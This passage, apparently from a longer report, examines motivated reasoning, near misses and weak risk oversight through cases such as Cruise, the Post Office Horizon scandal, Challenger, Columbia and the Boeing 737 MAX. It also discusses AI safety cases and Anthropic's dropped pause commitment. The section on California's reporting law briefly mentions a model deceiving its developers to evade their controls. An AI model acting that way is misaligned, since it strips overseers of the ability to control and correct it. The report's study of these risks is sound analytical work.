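Suppose one executive starts with a 1% probability that a system is dangerous, and another starts with 20%. They then see a test result that is five times as likely if the system is dangerous. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five for both, which raises the first executive's estimate to 4.8% and the second's to 56%. Both have used the test result correctly, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is engaged in motivated reasoning.

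Closer scrutiny of an unwelcome result can also be reasonable. A healthy student with no symptoms has some reason to doubt a paper test strip that indicates disease, so Ditto and Lopez's findings alone do not settle whether such scrutiny is motivated reasoning.

Researchers can separate the effects of motives from those of prior beliefs by assigning the motives at random. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, did this with 391 law students in a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading. Over half the students assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to argue against it. Prior beliefs cannot explain the gap, because the sides were assigned at random. At least one group's predictions must have been biased, although the true probability is unknown.

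Another solution is to construct evidence from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. The economist Michael Thaler asked people for an estimate they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher or that it was lower, and the source might or might not have been reliable. Because they considered both directions equally likely, neither message should have changed their opinion of the source. But people trusted the source more when its message suited their politics.

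Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" describes what happened to the law students, because such biases last after people give up the role and have no motive left. Building a coherent case for one side may change how people see the evidence. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes related experiments in which the assigned role biased people despite instructions to be fair. If the job itself causes the bias, removing a bonus tied to release will not eliminate it.

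Nobody assigns chief executives to companies at random, so an inquiry has to look for other signs of motivated reasoning. It can check whether leaders judged good and bad results by the same standard, and whether they refused tests that needed little time or money. It can also compare what they wrote in private with what they told outsiders. If the two differ, concealment is a better explanation than self-deception.

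### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and its report came out in January 2024. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, had known about the dragging before Cruise met federal safety officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but internet problems interfered at several, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging aloud.

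Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that the leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

The leaders knew what the car had done, but they may have deceived themselves about their duty to report it, by reasoning that showing a video would be enough. However, Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, and later evidence was more damaging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. That admission is more consistent with concealment than with self-deception, even if some people in the meetings sincerely thought they were being open.

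### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office scandal lasted much longer. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local British post offices were convicted of theft, false accounting and similar offences, using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, had bugs that could make money appear to be missing.

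In July 2025, in the first volume of a public inquiry's report, the retired judge Wyn Williams concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. That wording covers both concealment and self-deception, and documents from the time suggest that both occurred.

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager at the Post Office, wrote an internal paper defending its Horizon system. He later told the inquiry that his task had been to set out the reasons for confidence in Horizon. The paper warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that any appearance of doubt could halt its prosecutions. This is close to a textbook case of information avoidance, because a review could have shown managers whether Horizon was reliable, and one reason not to hold one was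 that people might learn the Post Office had doubts.

In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office then largely stopped prosecuting, but it went on defending Horizon in public, and people it had already prosecuted did not see Clarke's advice until 2020. An organisation that changes its conduct in private without changing its public story is probably concealing something, so sincere belief in Horizon is a poor explanation for the behaviour of those who had read the advice.

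The case of the chief executive, Paula Vennells, is harder to judge. In January 2015, before appearing in Parliament, she sent colleagues an e-mail about whether anyone could access branch accounts remotely. She asked for "the true answer", then added, "I need to say no it is not possible." Fujitsu staff did have such access. In Kunda's terms, she expressed both an accuracy goal and a directional goal in the same message. Vennells told the inquiry that she had been too trusting of the people who advised her. The e-mail is consistent with that account, but in it she also told those people which answer she wanted.

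Escalation of commitment may have contributed, since every conviction made an error more painful to admit. But later executives who had not started the prosecutions also defended Horizon, and the prospect of huge compensation claims gave them a reason to do so that required no self-deception.

### Safety cases written by developers

AI companies increasingly justify their decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Critics object that a developer writing its own safety case starts with the conclusion and then looks for support, which is how Kunda describes motivated reasoning. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a similar criticism of safety cases in other industries and recommended that engineers instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

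In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had failed to identify the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

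Slightly overrating each step of a safety case can make its conclusion seem much more certain than it is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not help criminals carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Assuming the components are independent, a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If the evidence supports only 97% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 81% (0.97⁷). A team that slightly overrates every component could therefore think the argument has a 5% chance of failing when the chance is about 19%.

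A judgement Anthropic made in February 2026 shows how hard it is to identify this bias from outside. To help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior AI researcher, the company surveyed 16 of its staff. Several gave answers suggesting that the model already could or might soon be able to. Anthropic questioned them again and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. If it questioned only the people who gave the unwelcome answer, it acted much like Ditto and Lopez's participants, who retested only when the strip showed an unwelcome result. But Anthropic explained that some of those answers had looked odd given the same people's other answers, which is a legitimate reason to ask again, and it disclosed the follow-up itself.

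An accusation of motivated reasoning does not refute a safety case, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, so they have to supply much of the evidence. But the accusation is a good reason to read a safety case only alongside the opposing argument, as a judge reads a lawyer's brief.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that such a promise made little sense while competitors kept advancing. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular reports on risk.

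The change can be read as a rationalisation. Anthropic had fast-moving competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so its main reason for dropping it already applied then. It changed its mind as its models became more capable and a pause became more likely and more expensive. Dropping the promise also suited a company with investors and growing sales.

It is also reasonable to think the revision was honest. If rivals carry on, a pause by one company prevents less of the harm, so the danger has to be greater to justify stopping. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but by 2026 it had more evidence that they would not. It had also made a similar argument before the revision, in the October 2024 version of the policy, which said that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent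 protection.

Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's stated reasons whether it was rationalising or had honestly reconsidered, because it would give the same reasons in either case. Its conduct is more informative. Its later decision to delay a model's training to improve security counts somewhat against the idea that it explains away every inconvenient danger. But when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it also removed a way to check, because under the old policy anyone could have compared its test results with that commitment.

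### The motives of people who raise alarms

People who warn about AI can also engage in motivated reasoning. Some have careers, donations or reputations that depend on the danger being real. Even a researcher who gives up a valuable job to issue a warning would find it painful to conclude later that the risk was small.

Good intentions can also lower people's standards of evidence. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning* describes experiments in which people thought that morally beneficial beliefs required less evidence than morally risky ones. Some participants even treated a belief's moral value as a reason to hold it. A campaigner who thinks alarm will save lives may therefore accept a weak study, as may a developer who thinks the company's next model will cure diseases.

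High stakes justify acting on weaker evidence, but the stopping rule already accounts for them through the size of the loss, L. If the evidence supports a 1% probability of a disaster that would cost $2 billion, the size of that loss is no reason to put the probability at 4%. Someone who raises the probability because the harm would be terrible counts the harm twice, and may call for a halt that the evidence does not support.

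A critic's motive, like a developer's, is a reason to check the evidence carefully, not to ignore it. The two sides' motives are also unlikely to cancel out, because a developer usually controls both the test results and the decision.

### Adversarial review and thresholds fixed in advance

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues found that negotiators who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Reminding Spamann's students to answer as neutral observers did not reduce their bias.

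A more specific task worked much better in the motorcycle case. Babcock and colleagues told half the pairs that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. The experiment had only 49 pairs, and some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted. But the method takes little effort, and a chief executive could ask the team behind a new model to write down the best reasons not to release it.

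Outside critics can look for weaknesses the team has missed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers have internal and external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in a safety case. Spamann's results suggest that critics will become biased towards their own side as well, so somebody who is neither the author nor the critic should make the decision.

It may also help if that person did not start the project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it.

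Making leaders justify their decisions is a less certain remedy. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgements, but only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. The evidence that accountability reduces escalation is weaker, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed replication of the original finding.

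A company can also fix a threshold before a test by writing down which result would stop the release, how many times the team may run the test, and who will decide. In the earlier example, a limit of one run would have kept the chance of passing a dangerous system at 20% instead of 49%. Leaders can still argue that a failed test was faulty, but they have to do so against a standard they accepted before they knew the result.

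A fixed threshold may be set at the wrong level, and a company that can never revise it will sometimes halt for no good reason. A sensible compromise is to let a company change a threshold for future models but not for one that has just failed. Each change could require an outside body's approval, since a company that sets its own threshold can also remove it.

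## How near misses come to be read as proof of safety

A safety threshold can become less strict without anyone deciding to change it, and this tends to happen after near misses. A near miss is an event in which a safeguard failed but chance or another safeguard prevented harm. People who remember only that nobody got hurt may conclude that the danger was small.

When an organisation repeatedly departs from its safety standard and nothing bad follows, it may come to accept the departure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Unlike a manager who knowingly skips a required test and hides the fact, managers in such an organisation record, discuss and approve the departure, and believe they are following the rules.

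Normalisation also differs from reasonably learning that a risk is small. Engineers often set cautious limits for a new machine and relax them as they come to understand it. They have good grounds for a looser limit if they can explain why a part wears and the wear stays within what they predicted. A run of safe flights is much weaker evidence, because a vehicle with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

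### What a near miss should do to an estimate

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its systems is fragile. A safeguard then fails, but the company escapes harm. Such a failure is six times as likely in a fragile system as in a sound one, and the chance of escaping harm after it is 80% if the system is fragile and 99% if it is sound.

A leader who counts only the harmless ending calculates the odds that the system is fragile as

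(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

A leader who also counts the failure calculates

(0.10 / 0.90) × 6 × (0.80 / 0.99) ≈ 0.54, a probability of about 35%.

The same near miss has reassured one leader and alarmed the other, and the alarmed one is right. Suppose the safeguard fails in 60% of uses if the system is fragile and in 10% if it is sound. The chance of harm on the next use is then about 4.3%, above the 2.5% stopping threshold in the earlier example. The leader who considers only the outcome estimates it at 1.1% and carries on.

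Repetition makes the error worse. After five such near misses, a leader who counts only the outcomes would put the chance of fragility below 4%, when it should be above 99%.

Some near misses are reassuring, however. If lightning disables the safeguard, and lightning strikes fragile and sound systems equally often, the failure is not evidence of fragility, and the escape is mild evidence that the system is sound. With these escape rates, a near miss should raise concern only if the failure is at least 1.24 times (0.99 / 0.80) as likely in a fragile system as in a sound one. A leader therefore needs to know why the safeguard failed before treating the outcome as reassuring.

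### The damaged seals on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and two rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint between segments. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced the problem to the 1970s.

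The designers had expected ignition pressure to tighten the joint, but a test in 1977 showed that the joint opened instead, which could stop the second ring from sealing. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable and warned in one memo of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause serious problems, and NASA kept the basic design.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the shuttle boosters' O-rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Managers did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight.

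In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, so it reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983. Several managers continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

Two rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Marshall concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". Unexpected erosion was now acceptable up to a limit, with a margin of about 5%.

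In January 1985 a shuttle launched with the joints between its booster segments at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol noted that cold made such leaks more likely, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". At the top-level review, the argument for flying relied partly on the backup ring, although Marshall had stopped counting it as a backup two years earlier.

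The calculated limit turned out to be wrong. In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. The second ring had also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it for each of the six shuttle flights before Challenger's last.

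Mulloy's explanation was that a weak leak test had missed a faulty ring, and that a higher-pressure test would catch any others. But he and Thiokol's engineers knew that the higher-pressure test could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas reach them.

By now some engineers were alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned a vice-president that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed account of the damage and recommended that flights continue while they worked on a fix. The team working on the fix got so little support that a Thiokol manager began an October report with "HELP!"

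The April 1985 flight is the best evidence of impaired judgement because the error is clear even without knowing what happened to Challenger. NASA had justified flying with damaged O-rings by calculating the maximum damage they could suffer. The damage on the April flight far exceeded that maximum, so the calculation no longer supported flying, but NASA kept flying.

### The teleconference on the eve of the launch

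On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Thiokol had no flight experience below 53°F. In its bench tests at 50°F, a compressed O-ring had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. Boisjoly compared sealing a gap with a cold ring to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

On a conference call with Marshall that began at about 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing reasons for accepting the joint. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight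 at 75°F.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol told NASA it supported the launch.

Lund later testified that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready to fly. That evening its managers tried to prove that the motor would fail, and when they couldn't, they approved the launch.

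The engineers were right about the cold, and better use of the data would have helped them. Participants had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

All four cold flights also came after NASA adopted the stronger leak test, which could explain part of the difference. But only six of the 15 flights since that change had damage in the joints between segments. If temperature had no effect, the chance that those six would include the four coldest flights is about 1 in 90. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it launched.

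### Why Vaughan rejected both wrongdoing and groupthink

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at both organisations either knew the joints were dangerous or should have known. Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan (1996) rejected that view in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, after studying the decision for ten years.

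Vaughan first looked for broken rules. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls discovering that the apparent violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Members of the Commission had treated the waivers as reckless, for example, but NASA's rules provided for them.

She found that the same sequence kept recurring. Engineers formally recorded a sign of danger and analysed it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each decision went only slightly beyond the previous one and became the starting point for the next. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

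Engineers who later objected had accepted some of this reasoning. Boisjoly testified that tests of the second ring had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions. He fought the January launch because the conditions were far from normal.

Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes how social scientists had also explained the launch as groupthink. Vaughan disagreed. The participants worked for two organisations at three sites and argued openly, so a close-knit group's desire for harmony is a poor explanation. She thought they were following shared rules about what counted as evidence. Under those rules, a danger that an engineer could not quantify carried little weight. In her view, schedule pressure mattered mainly because it had shaped what everyone considered normal.

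Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the night before it. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that having to prove that the launch was unsafe reversed normal practice, so Marshall's managers departed from custom even if they broke no written rule.

Normalisation also cannot explain decisions by senior officials who never learned of the problem. Those who approved the launch did not know about the launch constraint or Thiokol's original recommendation, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan attributes such gaps in knowledge to "structural secrecy", meaning that information gets lost between parts of a large organisation without anyone intending to hide it.

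### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but the accident board found that foam had probably come off on every flight. The part of the tank that shed the fatal piece had lost foam on about 10% of the flights with usable images.

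NASA's managers had come to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, they continued flying without fixing the cause. When engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers wanted evidence of danger first, but the engineers needed the images to find out whether there was any. In a later preface to her book, Vaughan discusses how a similar process led to both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. It recurred after 17 years under mostly different managers, which suggests that replacing the people involved is not enough.

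### Experiments on near misses

Unlike case studies of disasters, experiments can compare people who hear about a near miss with similar people who do not.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. The mission succeeded in one version, survived a flaw only by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, so the ratings show outcome bias, even though participants who read the near-miss version knew that luck had saved the mission from a flaw.

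In another experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same information about the risk of wheel damage, but only one group also read about past near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen wrote in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article that there was a 95% chance of a severe storm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of the students who knew of the near misses drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

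Dillon and Tinsley found that a rover's earlier escapes made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against another explanation they considered, that driving on was a sensible response to some evidence that the rover was tougher than its designers thought. If leaders react in the same way as these people, asking them to estimate the risk will not reveal the problem, because they may give the same number as before and worry about it less.

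Expertise does not seem to prevent the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports a study of hurricane insurance in which specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less cover after a near miss, just as members of the public did.

A near miss can also make people more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, though the scenarios were hypothetical.

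Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and explains that people are more likely to take precautions when they have information about the harm an event could have caused. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect what leaders do. "No customer data was lost" and "the attacker got through three of our four defences" could describe the same event, but a chief executive who reads only the first is more likely to feel reassured.

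### False alarms

A near miss should usually raise concern, but a false alarm, in which a warning goes off when there is no danger, can justifiably lower trust in the next warning. The two are easy to confuse because both end harmlessly. *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, notes that most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens. An investigator can tell them apart by checking whether a safeguard failed. The same check is worth making for the alerts of May to July 2026 that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

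Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who faced two hurricanes in 1996. Some evacuated for the first, Bertha, which then missed the state. That false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate for the second, Fran. By contrast, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings.

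A leader with good reason to trust an alarm less may still be wrong to ignore it. Suppose a serious danger arises in 1% of weeks, and an alarm detects 90% of these dangers but also goes off in 9% of safe weeks. About 10 in 11 alarms will be false. Yet the probability of danger after an alarm is about 9%, well above the 2.5% threshold for acting, so the leader should act every time. Ignoring the alarm would make sense only if it went off in more than about 35% of safe weeks.

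People often respond to unreliable alarms about as often as the alarms are correct. Most participants did this in an experiment published in 1995, in which James Bliss and colleagues gave them alarms of varying reliability. Someone who does this with an alarm that is correct 9% of the time will ignore 91% of its warnings, including most of the real ones. If people can't tell real alarms from false ones, and responding to an alarm is worthwhile even though it may be false, it is better to respond to all of them. Reducing false alarms is better still, as long as this doesn't also hide real dangers.

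### Near-miss reporting

Aviation has one of the best-known systems for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

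The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Its staff remove names from the reports and share the lessons across the industry. The FAA will generally not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

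The system's effect on accidents is hard to measure. A rise in voluntary reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that pilots have become more willing to report. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. People who use a reporting system may therefore miss the most useful lessons unless they look for the danger in events that seem minor.

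Leaders also influence whether staff recognise and report near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Madsen found NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of projects. Columbia launched during a period of low reporting. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung et al., 2021) found that hospital staff did not treat all near misses alike, and that feeling safe to speak mattered more when an event had come closer to causing harm.

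The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection modelled on aviation's shared records. It accepts events that nearly caused harm, but it relies heavily on press reports, so it is likely to miss safeguard failures that nobody outside the company noticed. The OECD separates AI "incidents", which cause harm, from "hazards", which plausibly could.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of its incident categories involve death or injury, which would exclude most near misses. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

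Cybersecurity offers a closer precedent for AI companies. Van Steen et al. (2026) point out that an attack that causes no harm may still have broken through some defences before another stopped it. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the Californian law offers the kind of protection that encourages pilots to report their own mistakes. An engineer who accidentally disables a safeguard, and notices before any harm occurs, still has good reason to fix it and tell nobody.

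## Weak risk oversight by boards and outside bodies

When an engineer does report a near miss, the report usually goes to the managers running the project, who may decide that it needs no action. Someone outside management must then be able to find out and object. Risk oversight is the duty and power of a board, regulator or outside auditor to learn of serious risks and check how management handles them. Directors should know which dangers could ruin the company or hurt many people, and step in if management handles one badly, though they do not have to run safety tests themselves.

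Overseers need information that does not come only from management, the competence to understand it, the power to act on it, and the willingness to use that power. A board that hears about tests only from the chief executive will share the chief executive's mistakes about them. Directors who know nothing about AI may receive a full account of a system deceiving its testers and not see why it matters. An outside auditor may understand the danger but have no power to stop anything. A board with full legal authority may not want to use it against a chief executive its members admire.

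Oversight fails if a board lacks any one of four things: information about the danger, the expertise to understand it, the courage to confront it, or the legal power to act. If each is present in 80% of dangerous cases, independently of the others, oversight works in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). Even a board of fearless experts with full legal powers will catch only 20% of dangers if it learns of only 20%.

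### Why directors hold back

Directors often depend on the chief executive they supervise, who controls much of what they hear and may have helped to choose them. Many directors are also chief executives elsewhere. Westphal and Zajac argued in *Defections from the Inner Circle* that such directors tend to protect fellow executives from tighter control, but may come to favour it once their own boards have imposed it on them.

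Colleagues can also shun directors who press for change. James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors and chief executives of large American companies for *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003). Some directors had helped a board take more control over management, for example by removing the chief executive or separating that job from the chair's. Colleagues on their other boards then tended to leave them out of informal meetings, ask for their opinions less often and ignore their comments in discussion. Directors treated this way were less likely to take part in such changes again.

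Directors who challenge management may be difficult colleagues for other reasons, so the study does not prove that their challenges caused the coldness. The penalty may be weaker now, because it depends on people sitting on several boards. Chu and Davis (2016) report that at least 75 people held five major American board seats in 1994, but only one director sat on five boards of S&P 500 companies in 2012. But AI is a small industry in which many founders, investors and directors know each other, so a director who offends one of them may still have a lot to lose.

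### Risk officers in the financial crisis

The best evidence on whether stronger oversight prevents losses comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk management of 72 listed American bank groups, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

Four of the six items in the score concerned the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole bank. They recorded whether the bank had one, whether the officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two recorded whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

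Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a share's average loss on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself at other times.

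By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one cannot explain why some banks did better that year. Many of the officers were not very senior. Across all the years studied, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid people in only about a fifth of cases. In 69% of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance.

The main difficulty is telling whether a stronger risk officer reduces risk, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a stronger risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores than others in the following decade, as if they had learned little from it. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but the researchers accept that the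 two explanations are very hard to separate.

In ordinary years, share returns were no higher at banks with strong risk controls than at other banks, so investors may see little reason to demand better oversight until a crisis has begun.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

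Shareholders obtained internal records and sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. According to Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's September 2021 ruling, the records appeared to show that before the second crash, no board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. They also appeared to show that the board set aside no regular time for safety and did not require management to report on it.

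Boeing's board changed its oversight little after the first 737 MAX crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the board about a week later. The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November 2018, in an optional call, and management assured them that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs. In April, after the second crash, they set up a committee to review aircraft design and development, and in August they set up a permanent safety committee.

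Zurn allowed the case to continue. According to Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors*, the court found that the directors had failed to set up a reporting system for aircraft safety and had turned "a blind eye to a red flag". At that stage a court takes the shareholders' allegations as true, and no trial later tested them. But the lack of a safety committee and the decision in February both appear in records from before the second crash, so neither is a product of hindsight.

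The board might have uncovered the danger by asking better questions, because some people at Boeing already knew about it. According to a September 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session. The pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, which had to approve the aircraft.

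The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The regulator therefore relied on information from people whose employer wanted approval.

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even after its own analysis estimated in December 2018 that the aircraft might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It had the expertise to understand this figure and the power to ground the aircraft, but it thought new instructions to pilots would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing worked on a fix.

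### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a way of learning about the company's most serious risks, and not to knowingly ignore the warnings that reach them. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Directors do not breach it just because they made a poor decision or a reasonable reporting system missed something. However, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Boeing* that directors who neglect to oversee a core risk may be personally liable to the company's shareholders.

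Claims that directors breached their duty to oversee risk are very hard to win, because shareholders have to show bad faith. Boeing's directors settled one for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports, but their insurers paid. The duty may still encourage boards to create safety committees and record their discussions.

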